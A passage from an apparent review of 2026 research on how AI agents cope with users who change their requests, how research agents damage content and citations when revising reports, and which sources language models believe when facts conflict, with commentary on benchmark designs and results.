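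The limit on calls also differed between models. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 hit it more readily, so the researchers gave them 200 calls per turn, and DeepSeek then scored 76 both with and without changes. The models that scored zero got no such increase, so ranking the models by their coding scores would mean very little. GPT 5.1 scored 50 with two reveals and 62 with two revisions, and it dropped to zero only in conversations with switches, perhaps because the agent also spends calls on each coding task that the user abandons.

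The samples are small too. Each coding task is worth two points, so GPT 5.5's fall from 86 to 80 is a difference of three tasks, and its apparent improvement after revisions is a difference of two. On the search questions, GPT 5.5 did worse with two reveals (46) than with all six changes (57), even though the six include two reveals. Treating the results as independent samples of 100, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Longer conversations might also help by allowing more searches, because the limit was 50 per turn. But GPT 5.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 45 after two reveals and 34 after all six changes, so chance is the simpler explanation.

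### The disagreement over reveals

With two reveals, GPT 5.5 lost 3 points in maths and 4 on database questions, while GPT 5.1 lost 1 point in maths and none on database questions. The average losses were much larger in the sharded experiments of Laban and colleagues, at 27 points in maths and 52 on database queries. Laban and Neville worked on both studies, and the user takes nothing back in either set of conditions.

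One difference is the number of pieces, though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With two reveals, Tack and colleagues' user gives the whole problem in three messages instead of one small piece at a time, and the first message already contains at least one condition. Fewer pieces should mean fewer false starts, but Laban and colleagues found that dividing a task into only two pieces already made GPT-4o much less reliable.

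Tack and colleagues count only the last answer, which is a stricter rule than accepting a correct answer from any turn. This should have made their losses larger, so scoring can't explain why they were smaller.

Reasoning does not seem to explain the difference either. Tack and colleagues ran their models at default reasoning settings, usually medium, but switching reasoning off barely changed GPT 5.1's scores in conversations with six changes. They did not report the same comparison for conversations with reveals alone. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but The Decoder reported that models from GPT-5 onward still did much worse on the sharded tasks.

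How the two studies divide a task better explains the results for the database questions. Tack and colleagues count the whole structure of the query as part of the task itself: which columns to return, which tables to join, and how to group and sort the results. Only the filters count as conditions. A user who reveals a condition is therefore adding a filter, such as a year of birth before 1950, to a query whose structure is already settled, and the model can add it without redoing anything. This fits the translation experiment, in which piecemeal delivery did little harm.

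That explanation works less well for maths, where a new fact can overturn the whole calculation. The simulated user's wording may matter more there. Tack and colleagues' user introduces new facts with phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention", which signal that the model's last answer was based on incomplete information. Laban and colleagues' terse user probably gives less warning. Running the same models on the same problems with both kinds of user would test this.

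The disagreement is also limited to maths and databases. When users revealed their requests piece by piece, GPT 5.5 lost 19 points on search questions and GPT 5.1 lost 22 points on coding, although GPT 5.5 lost much less on coding and GPT 5.1 much less on search. The maths scores therefore don't show that agents can now handle piecemeal requests.

### Superseded values and withdrawn conditions

Tack and colleagues' users never withdraw a condition without replacing it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, include withdrawals in a benchmark called IntentFlux. They treat a request as a set of separate goals, G, which the user can edit with three operations:

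Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}

Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}

Replace(g, g′): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a user wants a short program that filters a list of numbers:

| Edit | Conditions now in force |
|---|---|
| Opening request | Keep the odd numbers |
| Add "largest first" | Keep the odd numbers, largest first |
| Add "no duplicates" | Keep the odd numbers, largest first, no duplicates |
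| Replace "odd" with "even" | Keep the even numbers, largest first, no duplicates |
| Delete "no duplicates" | Keep the even numbers, largest first |

Given the list 4, 3, 2, 4, the program should return 4, 4, 2. If the agent still removes duplicates, the program returns 4, 2. If the agent stops removing duplicates but keeps the odd numbers instead of the even ones, the program returns 3. An automatic test catches both mistakes.

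IntentFlux calls a value that the user later replaces, such as "odd", a variant, and a condition that the user later withdraws, such as "no duplicates", a decoy. Zhang and colleagues keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the verdict of the task's grader. This is useful because otherwise an agent could ignore the withdrawal and still pass.

The main test set has 125 tasks that involve writing code, solving maths problems, querying databases, issuing commands to software, writing captions for tables and summarising documents. The simulated user can introduce up to one variant per goal at the easy level, three at the medium level and five at the hard level, and up to the same number of decoys in total. In a larger set of 627 tasks, conversations averaged 13 turns at the easy level and 37 at the hard level. The simulated user ends each conversation by asking for the final answer without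 restating the request.

The table gives the share of tasks for which each model received full marks:

| Model | Single message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
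| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

The single-message scores look low because 42 of the tasks are captions and summaries, on which full marks are almost impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on them in either condition. It succeeded on 79 of the other 83 tasks when it had the final request in one message, and on 33 at the hard level. Every model scored much lower at the hard level, and these drops were large compared with the differences between models. Qwen3.6 Plus had the highest score with a single message but the second lowest at the hard level, so how well a model handles complete requests is a poor guide to how well it handles changing ones.

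These scores are less direct evidence of intent drift than the benchmark's design suggests, because agents can fail for reasons other than obeying outdated information. The researchers read some of the conversations in which the user had deleted a goal and found that agents often correctly left it out of the final answer. In the software commands, a common error after a replacement was to put the new value in the wrong field, which means the agent had noticed the change but still failed. The benchmark guarantees that obeying outdated information leads to failure, but the paper does not report how many failures were caused this way.

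### A control of equal length

Conversations with more changes are also longer, and long contexts alone might hurt performance. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete final request in the first message, then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. These conversations had the same number of turns as the ones with changes, and the user's messages had a similar total length (about 13,200 characters, against 14,600). The scores here are averages that include partial marks.

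The model scored 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 in the conversations with changes. Length accounts for the drop of 0.044 between the single message and the control, about a seventh of the total loss of 0.309.

All of that seventh comes from the 21 maths problems, where the model's score fell from 0.952 with a single message to 0.667 in both the control and the conversations with changes. Without the maths problems, the averages are 0.743 for a single message, 0.747 for the control and 0.429 with changes. Length therefore explains none of the loss on the other tasks, but it could explain the loss on maths. The paper attributes the maths result to the model committing to an answer too early. Tack and colleagues found no such drop when they lengthened maths conversations, but they added only three turns and used a different model, GPT 5.1.

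The user in the control states everything at the start, so the control removes the gradual build-up of the request as well as the replacements and withdrawals. Some of the gap between 0.734 and 0.469 may therefore be the loss from gradual build-up that Laban and colleagues measured. A further control in which the user adds the goals one at a time and changes none of them could separate the two effects.

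The size of the gap is also uncertain. On the same 125 tasks, Qwen3.5-122B averages 0.469 with changes in this comparison, 0.367 in an experiment at medium difficulty, and 0.240 at medium difficulty in the comparison of eight models. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen's average equals its share of full marks, which means that it got no partial credit for captions or summaries, although it got some in the control experiment. All three averages are far below 0.734, so the direction of the result is not in doubt.

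The effect was smaller when the agent could use live tools for deliveries, shops and travel bookings. Qwen3.5-122B's partial-credit score across 100 tasks fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the user changed the request and did not restate it at the end, but it fully completed 19% of tasks in both cases.

### Changes that the user does not announce

Real users sometimes change their minds without saying so. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) combine such silent changes with requests that are faulty from the start. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, comes from a different team than IntentFlux.

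The opening request may leave out a condition, give a wrong value, rest on a false assumption or be ambiguous. The researchers check each fault by running the task. If the user leaves out a price limit, for example, more products should count as correct. During the conversation, the user may add, drop or replace a condition, or want something else altogether, without telling the agent. Sometimes a question from the agent makes the user reconsider. The user answers later questions according to the new wish, but the agent has to ask to learn of the change.

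The user has limited patience, which starts at 10 units in the standard setting. Each question uses 2 units and each rejected proposal uses 4, so an agent that asks three questions has enough left for only one rejection. Using tools doesn't reduce patience.

The table compares an agent that never asks questions with one that asks whenever it seems useful. Both use DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the figures are average task scores in percent:

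| Setting | Never asks, no changes | Never asks, silent changes | Asks, no changes | Asks, silent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 61.6 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 54.8 |
| Retail customer service | 73.4 | 49.9 | 86.9 | 67.6 |
| Airline customer service | 56.9 | 46.6 | 62.5 | 55.3 |

Silent changes lowered scores in every setting, most of all in retail. Asking questions helped a lot in customer service but barely in shopping, and it helped most when a request had several faults. When an airline request had four faults, the agent that asked questions scored 46.5 and the one that never asked scored 6.8.

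When an agent fails after a change that altered the correct answer, Zhang and colleagues also check whether its final submission would have satisfied the user's previous wish, which IntentFlux does not measure. For the agent that asks questions, this was true of 72% of such failures in retail, 41% in airline service and 8% in shopping.

Not all of this is misreading, because the conversation may contain no trace of the change, whereas in IntentFlux it contains everything the agent needs. For the standard type of user, the first change can take effect when the agent makes its first proposal. The simulator makes the change 60% of the time and then evaluates the proposal against the new wish. An agent that has done exactly what the user asked can therefore be rejected and lose 4 of its 10 units of patience, and 70% of rejections give no hint about what was wrong. The benchmark is a better test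 of whether agents check with the user and recover from a rejection than of whether they understand what the user has told them.

The researchers also looked for such problems in 16,596 sessions with a commercial agent. Among the sessions on which two language-model judges strictly agreed, 23.7% contained a mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. This figure includes badly worded requests, so it does not measure how often users change their minds.

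### Changes in the middle of a task on the web

A user may change a request after a web agent has already filled in forms. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, study this with InterruptBench, a benchmark that adapts 165 tasks on five kinds of site: a forum, a code repository, a shop, a shop's administration pages and a map. By default, the user interrupts about 60% of the way through the steps the agent would otherwise have taken, and adds a detail, corrects a mistake or retracts a condition. The agent then continues from the page it has reached.

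Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models. According to the published counts, it completed 55% of tasks after an addition, 54% after a correction and 52% after a retraction. Without the interruption, it met the final request in 13%, 2% and 30% of cases, respectively.

Those lower figures come from comparison runs in which the agent never receives the update but its result must still satisfy the updated request, so they do not measure how well the agent works undisturbed. The comparison shows that agents make some use of an interruption. Zou and colleagues report no run in which the agent had the complete request from the beginning, which they would have needed to measure how much an interruption harms performance. Opus's improvement from 5% with no interruptions to 42% with three is unsurprising, because each interruption supplied information that the task required.

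The 30% for retractions also suggests a flaw in the tasks. The researchers intended every interruption to change the answer an agent would give. But in 50 of the 165 tasks, Opus satisfied the final request without learning that the user had dropped a condition, presumably because in many of them the condition didn't affect the answer. IntentFlux avoids this problem by discarding decoys that an agent can obey without failing.

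The most instructive evidence is a single case in which a user asks an agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the map, enters a starting point in the centre of the city and requests a route. The user then says that the trip should start from Randyland, elsewhere in the city. In the failed attempt, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful one, it changes the "From" field and recalculates both routes before answering. The old starting point is on the web page as well as in the conversation, so the agent has to correct the form even if it understands the user's message.

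## Experiments with research agents that revise reports or interpret a priority

A research agent's report can run to thousands of words and dozens of links, so a follow-up request can damage parts the user never mentioned. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents revise their reports in response to comments, and measured the content and citations before and after. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, but they also lost earlier content and weakened the support for their citations.

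The experiment is relevant to how agents misread changing requests, but only partly to their reliance on poor sources. It measures whether a cited source supports the claim, not whether the source is credible, so the supplement seller's page would count as a perfect citation.

### How Mr Dre scores a revision

The Mr Dre test suite uses 266 research questions from three existing collections. Each question has a rubric listing what a good report should cover. The rubrics average 13 to 26 items, depending on the collection.

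After the first report, a simulated user gives one of three kinds of feedback. Content feedback asks for something that the rubric requires and the report lacks, such as an explanation of how a small, high-quality dataset can match a much larger one. Format feedback asks for a change in presentation that should leave the content unchanged, such as a glossary or more bold type. Self-reflection feedback only tells the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. The user never takes back an earlier request, so the experiment can detect when an agent drops something it should have kept, but not intent drift.

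A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each rubric item 0, 0.5 or 1 for absent, partial or complete coverage. The report's coverage is the average of these scores, weighted by importance. Two more measures compare the new version with the old one:

Incorporation rate = requested items that the new version covers completely / all requested items

Break rate = items whose score fell / items that scored above 0 before

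(For format feedback, the model simply judges whether the agent followed the comment.) To score the citations, the model splits the report into single claims and checks them against the pages they cite:

Citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

Claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a rubric has ten equally important items. The first report covers six completely, two partly and two not at all, so its coverage is (6 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 70%. The user asks for one of the missing items. The agent adds it, but also shortens a section, which leaves one complete item only partly covered, and deletes another complete item. The incorporation rate is 1/1 = 100%, but the agent has damaged two of the eight items that the first report covered at least partly, so the break rate is 2/8 = 25% and coverage falls from 70% to 65%.

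Suppose also that the first report makes 40 claims and cites a page for 20 of them, and that the cited pages support 15. Its faithfulness is 15/20 = 75% and its groundedness is 15/40 = 37.5%. If the new version makes 40 claims, cites a page for 16 and has support for 10, faithfulness falls to 62.5% and groundedness to 25%. A missing citation lowers groundedness as much as a wrong one, because the model checks claims only against the pages that the report cites.

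### The agents do what the user asks and damage the rest

Chen and colleagues tested five agents from 2025: the smaller version of OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini, and the open-model agents Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. Break rates in the table are percentages. Changes in faithfulness are in percentage points and are simple means over the three collections. Tongyi has no citation scores because its developers did not train it to cite.

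| Agent | Break rate: content | Break rate: format | Break rate: self-reflection | Faithfulness: content | Faithfulness: format | Faithfulness: self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 | −14.5 | −14.4 | −6.6 |
| Sonar | 34.3 | 27.8 | 20.5 | −19.5 | −33.8 | −61.3 |
| LangChain | 38.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 | −6.9 | −3.6 | −5.5 |
| Tongyi | 31.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 | – | – | – |
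| DR Tulu | 23.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 | −4.8 | −2.3 | −4.1 |

On average, 31% of the items that a report had covered got worse after content feedback, and 21% after format feedback. The paper's abstract gives a range of 16–28%, which matches the range of the agents' averages over all three kinds of feedback, from DR Tulu (16%) to Sonar (28%).

The format results are more surprising, since nobody had asked for a change in content. In one case, a user asked an agent to vary the sentence length in an article about the software company Palantir. The new version has shorter, livelier sentences but drops a paragraph explaining how Palantir went public and where its early revenue came from.

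An item can count as broken when its coverage only drops from complete to partial, and a strict or erratic judge could inflate the count. Two of the researchers therefore reviewed 60 judgements on 30 broken items and agreed with about 96% of them, so most of the losses are probably real. It is less clear how much of the loss the comments caused, because two independent reports on the same question would also differ in coverage, and Chen and colleagues have no such pair for comparison. DR Tulu's coverage barely changed after content feedback even though almost a quarter of its covered items got worse. This suggests that the new version also picked up items that the user had not requested, as it would if the agent had started afresh.

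The break rate was lower when one comment contained several requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents make less disruptive edits when they have more to fix. Users may do better to send their comments together than one by one.

Total coverage is a fairer test of whether revision helped, because it includes the gains. It fell significantly for all five agents after format feedback, and for all but DR Tulu after content feedback. After self-reflection, the fall was significant only for OpenAI's agent and Sonar, while LangChain's reports improved by 3 to 4 points.

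### Different reasons for the loss of citation support

The faithfulness scores fell for several different reasons. After content feedback, OpenAI's agent made fewer claims with citations, and a smaller share of those claims were supported. Its first reports averaged 29.3 cited claims, of which 20.6 (70%) were supported. Its revised reports averaged 23.0, of which 11.4 (50%) were supported.

DR Tulu's number of supported claims barely changed, from 43.0 to 42.4, while its number of cited claims rose from 62.9 to 65.8. Its score fell mostly because it added citations that did not support its claims. LangChain's self-revised reports contained slightly more supported claims than before, but they also contained about ten more claims in total, and few of the new ones had support. This makes the supported claims in those reports harder to pick out.

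Sonar is the extreme case. When the user told it to reflect on its report, it returned a version with no citations 68% of the time. In the revised reports that still had citations, only about 40% of the cited claims were supported, compared with 77% in the first reports.

Some of the damage may affect the format of the citations more than the evidence. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the first version of a report on the DeepSeek models has 34 numbered references. The revised version lists 20 and omits the numbers in the text, so a reader can't tell which source is supposed to support which claim.

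The scoring is also imperfect. A small model summarises each cited page before the judge reads it, which saves money but can make a supported claim look unsupported if the summary leaves out the relevant passage. These errors should affect both versions of a report, so they would distort each version's score more than the change in score between versions.

### Later rounds of comments

On a subset of 75 harder questions, the simulated user kept commenting until each agent had written four versions. Chen and colleagues compare the results with an ideal agent that makes every requested change and breaks nothing. By the fourth version, coverage was 9% (OpenAI) to 26% (Sonar) below that ideal. The agents still broke 20 to 30% of what they had covered before. Faithfulness and groundedness declined over the turns for every agent that cites sources.

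They report that the break rates are significantly above zero in every round, but this test is almost uninformative, because a break rate cannot be negative and a single broken item puts it above zero.

The figure most relevant to misread requests is the share of the user's earlier comments that the latest version still satisfies. For Sonar, this share fell from 90% in the second version to 66% in the fourth. The user had explicitly asked for these changes, the agent had made most of them, and the requests were still in its context. Undoing those changes is a clearer failure to follow the user than most of the breakage, which involves rubric items that belong in a good report but that nobody told the agent to keep.

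### Two fixes that protect the text but not the citations

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turns the user's comment into a step-by-step edit plan, followed by a standing instruction to make only those edits. In the second, a separate model that is good at following instructions takes over the revision, with up to ten web searches if it needs them. These are the results for content feedback on the 75 questions:

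| Agent and method | Change in coverage | Break rate | Change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | −3.7 | 29.6 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | +0.6 | 25.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5 | −8.4 |

The reviser cut the break rate by almost two-thirds, so agents can change a report without ruining it. But with both agents, the reviser left citation support worse than no remedy did. Only the edit plan for DR Tulu improved both the break rate and citation support.

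Format feedback gave smaller gains. When the reviser reformatted DR Tulu's reports, however, faithfulness fell by only 1.4 points but groundedness fell by 20.1. Groundedness is roughly faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims that have a citation, so that share must have dropped from about 77% to about 49%. The reviser apparently removed links while reformatting.

The other losses may occur because a reviser works from finished prose and not from the source pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes through a research system in which several agents pass material to one another. Snippets that the searching agent took from a single document had mistakes 3.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the agent that combined several documents into notes. The system wrote each report only once, but a revision adds another step of the same kind. Telling the coordinating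 agent not to use uncited information reduced its share of the errors only from 84.7% to 77.0%.

If an editor makes errors because it works without the sources, showing it the sources should help. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an editor that receives excerpts from the pages already retrieved, each linked to its citation. In one report, editing corrected a table that had given a study's location as "Arab Region" and its size as 3,348 participants, when the study covered 280 students and 50 staff in Jordan. In another report, editing made the attribution worse. The developers call this work exploratory because they enlarged the test sets after looking at the first results.

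A stronger model might also help. Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's larger o3 version on ten questions. After content feedback, it broke 19.1% of covered items and its faithfulness fell by 4.6 points. Both results are better than the smaller version's, but ten questions are too few for a comparison.

### Comments on the research instead of the report

A user may also tell an agent to research differently, without saying what is missing. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate such advice with a language model, which turns patterns in what a report covered and missed into two or three recommendations. In a task about detecting deepfakes, one recommendation was to work from the primary legislative texts instead of describing a general regulatory trend. The next version of the report gave the EU AI Act's formal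 identifier, the relevant obligations and the date for compliance. The report's score rose from 50 to 79, although it lost a statistic on harm to women.

The researchers ran three models inside LangChain's framework on 50 tasks from the DRACO benchmark. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived the tasks in *DRACO* from real requests to Perplexity's research agent and worked with experts to write an average of 39 criteria for each. About five criteria per task concern "citation quality", by which they mean citing primary source documents.

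Like Mr Dre, this study found that agents lose content when they revise. The first round of advice raised overall scores by 8 to 15 points, but the agents also lost 13 to 17% of the criteria they had already satisfied. The second round raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 4.0 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 1.3, but lowered GPT-4.1's by 5.0. Self-reflection changed scores by less than 3 points in either direction. The percentages of lost content are not directly comparable between the studies, because DRACO's criteria are all-or-nothing, whereas Mr Dre also counts a drop from complete to partial coverage as a loss.

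On citations, the two studies seem to disagree. DRACO's citation-quality score, out of 100, rose with each round of advice:

| Model | First report | After self-reflection | After first advice | After second advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.9 | 44.3 | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 50.1 | 55.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.7 | 58.6 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

Both results can be true, since the measures differ. An agent that replaces a news summary with an official filing improves its citation quality on DRACO, even if the filing doesn't contain the claim attached to it. Both studies tested LangChain's framework with GPT-4.1-mini. Its citation support fell by about 7 points after Mr Dre's content feedback, and its citation quality rose by about 10 points after the first round of advice. But the tasks and comments differed, so this does not show that a single revision had both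 effects.

The advice probably improved the citations directly. Sabharwal and colleagues call the improvement indirect because they don't tell the agent which documents to cite. But the model that writes the advice has information about which kinds of source the report missed, and both of their printed examples recommend kinds of document to use. After self-reflection, which provides no such hint, the two GPT models gained about 3 points and DeepSeek lost 5. Agents seem able to find more authoritative sources when told what to look for, but they often don't look for them unprompted.

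An agent that is told which source to use may still fail to get the data it needs from it. In a task about the finances of CME Group, an exchange operator, GPT-4.1 first relied on annual data from third-party sites and was advised to use the company's quarterly filings. It then found one of the two quarterly cash-flow figures but declared the other unavailable, so every calculation that needed the missing figure failed. It also replaced a correct profit figure with a wrong one and left out a $500 million debt that the first version had listed. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

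Sabharwal and colleagues attribute the lost content to agents writing each version from scratch. In its second revision, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its links and less than 2% of its five-word sequences, and it no longer met 24% of the criteria it had satisfied. DeepSeek kept 54% of its links and 27% of its sequences, and no longer met 9% of its criteria. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on three models that differ in other ways. For example, DeepSeek's final reports were about four times as long as GPT-4.1's, which leaves more room for old material. GPT-4.1 replaced nearly three-quarters of its links, but its citation-quality score rose slightly, so an agent can discard most of its sources without ending up with worse ones.

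They also find that a further revision helps most when the previous version scored low. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because a report that scored low through bad luck will tend to score higher next time, whatever the agent does.

### Do the two failures occur together?

Mr Dre comes closest to measuring both failures in the same conversations, and its results suggest that they do not simply rise and fall together. Sonar broke the least content after self-reflection, but that is also when it lost by far the most citation support. LangChain's agent had the highest break rate of all after content feedback but only a modest loss of support. The separate reviser preserved more of the text but less of the evidence. These comparisons use averages, and Chen and colleagues do not report whether the individual reports that dropped a user's earlier request also had the worst citations.

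No published study appears to rate the credibility of an agent's sources at each turn of a conversation. DRACO's citation quality is the nearest substitute, but a primary document is not always credible. For example, the supplement company's own safety statement is a primary source for what the company claims, but that does not make the claims credible. Audits of deployed systems, including *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), rate credibility and support separately, but only for one answer at a time.

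The missing measurement would not be hard to make. *Dr. Bench* (2025), one of the three collections Mr Dre draws on, supplies a list of trustworthy links with every question, but Chen and colleagues use only its rubrics. Counting how many citations match those links before and after each revision would give a rough first answer. The count would miss good sources outside the list, but this limitation would apply equally to every version of a report.

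### A priority that the user does not define

An agent may also have to interpret a request before there is any report to revise. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, studied what agents do when a user says what matters but not how to judge it. The study has no follow-up turns, so it tests how agents fill in what a request leaves open, but not whether they keep up with later changes to it.

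Two agents, one running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and the other Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, compared the business prospects of Microsoft and Alphabet over the next five years. One version of the prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth potential, another to long-term business resilience, and a third set no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, for 36 runs in all.

Of the 24 reports with a priority, 21 focused on it, and the other three gave growth and resilience equal weight. A check of whether the agents had followed the instruction would therefore have found little wrong. But the agents judged growth in different ways. Four OpenAI reports ranked Microsoft higher on growth because they considered risk or predictability, while two Anthropic reports ranked Alphabet higher because they considered the pace of growth. This contrast rests on few cases, since the other six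 growth reports named no clear winner on growth. However, two more Anthropic reports, written under the other prompts, also put Alphabet ahead because of its pace.

On resilience, all nine reports that named a winner chose Microsoft, again for different reasons. The six from OpenAI's agent said that Microsoft depends less on advertising and the economic cycle, and the three from Anthropic's agent cited its credit ratings. A credit rating measures how likely a company is to repay its debts, but a user who asks about resilience may be worried about something else.

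Like the request for "trials only", the prompts had more than one reasonable meaning, so none of these readings is a mistake. Some of the criteria also look like the agent's defaults rather than responses to the user, since every OpenAI report said that Alphabet had more upside, whatever the prompt.

The choice of sources did not explain the choice of criteria either. OpenAI's agent took 94% of its citations from nine documents that it used under all three prompts, mostly the companies' own filings. Anthropic's agent cited five times as many sources per report but wrote from the search results alone, without opening any pages. Its search terms varied with the priority, but its sources did not detectably differ. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) similarly found, according to Sharma and Suchdev's summary, that differences between users appeared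 more clearly in the agents' final recommendations than in their searches. Sharma and Suchdev did not rate the credibility of the sources or check the financial claims. A company's filing is good evidence of last year's revenue, but it may be less reliable about its prospects, which the company has an interest in presenting well.

No agent asked what the priority meant, but this is weak evidence of unwillingness to ask, because the researchers submitted the runs in batches and nobody was there to reply. *IDRBench* (2026) tests each model with and without a chance to consult a simulated user, allowing one round of clarification during planning, up to three during the research and one at the writing stage. The simulated user bases its answers on a finished report, so its goal is already fixed, whereas a person who asks for "growth" may not have decided yet between the faster-growing company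 and the safer one.

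## Controlled tests of which sources models believe

Research agents find better documents when someone tells them what kind to look for, but this doesn't show what a model does when two sources contradict each other. Researchers can test that by inventing both the facts and the sources, so that the model can't rely on what it learned in training to choose between them. These experiments provide evidence about reliance on poor sources, but almost all of them use a single, unchanging user request, so they cannot detect intent drift.

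### Two birth dates for Sarah Kim

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, events and the like. The two tables in a pair differ in a single value. In one pair, the first table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the second gives 14 August 1987, and the model has to pick one. A header attributes each table to an invented source, which may be a government office such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a local newspaper, a private person or a social media user. Every model saw all 7,440 pairs in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position alone.

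The measure of preference is the change in the model's answer once the sources have names:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

P is the probability that the model gives to answer A, C is the pair of tables without sources, and C′ is the same pair with sources. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 60% when that table comes first and neither table has a source. When the 1986 table is attributed to the registry and the 1987 table to a social media user, the probability rises to 75%, a shift of 15 points. In the reverse order, the 1986 date might start at 40% and rise to 57%, a shift of 17 points. The model's preference for the registry is the average of the two shifts, 16 points. This calculation removes the effects of table order and of any difference in how plausible the two dates look.

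### Institutions ahead of individuals

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. The preference for high-circulation newspapers disappeared when Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figures as article numbers, so large numbers alone did not explain it.

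Personal traits mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles, as well as newspapers from the same place as the subject.

None of this shows that the models judge well, since neither birth date is true. A civil registry is a sensible authority on birth dates, but the researchers warn that no ranking of sources suits every context. When the tables have no sources, the best answer is arguably that the question can't be settled. When the researchers offered that option, nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less, whether or not the tables had sources.

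The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them tables. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and comparison, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, favoured younger people when choosing between tables but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. A developer who checks a model by asking which sources it trusts may therefore get a conventional answer that doesn't predict what the model will do.

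Models show a similar gap with real publishers. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) attached the names of real news outlets, journals and shops to items with the same content. They tested 12 models and found wide variation in how well stated rankings matched choices. Some preferences were sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. But recognition depended on the form of the name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its handle on the social network X. An agent that searches the web often sees only a handle or an address, and an impostor can choose one that resembles a trusted name.

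### A second copy counts for more than a second witness

Schuster and colleagues next tested a government office against social media users and strengthened the users' side in three ways. The last column gives the average change in preference relative to having one table from each side.

| How the social media claim appears | Copies of the table | Users named | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
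| Two tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table naming both users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| The same user's table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |

Every model switched to the social media claim when the table containing it appeared twice. When a single table named two users as its source, the models still preferred the government's claim. A second copy added about 30 points, while a second user added only 4 to 6. The second user should have counted for more, because repeating a claim adds no evidence, whereas a second person may add some (though not much if the two accounts match word for word). In most cases, the models even preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table that named one.

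Telling models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better in the one small model the researchers tried.

Repeated evidence can sway a model even when the copies are paraphrased. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B was given documents that contradicted the answer it would have given by itself. One or two documents changed its answer only if their evidence was distinct, but with more documents, paraphrases of the same evidence became more effective than new evidence. A search that returns one press release from five websites would create much the same situation.

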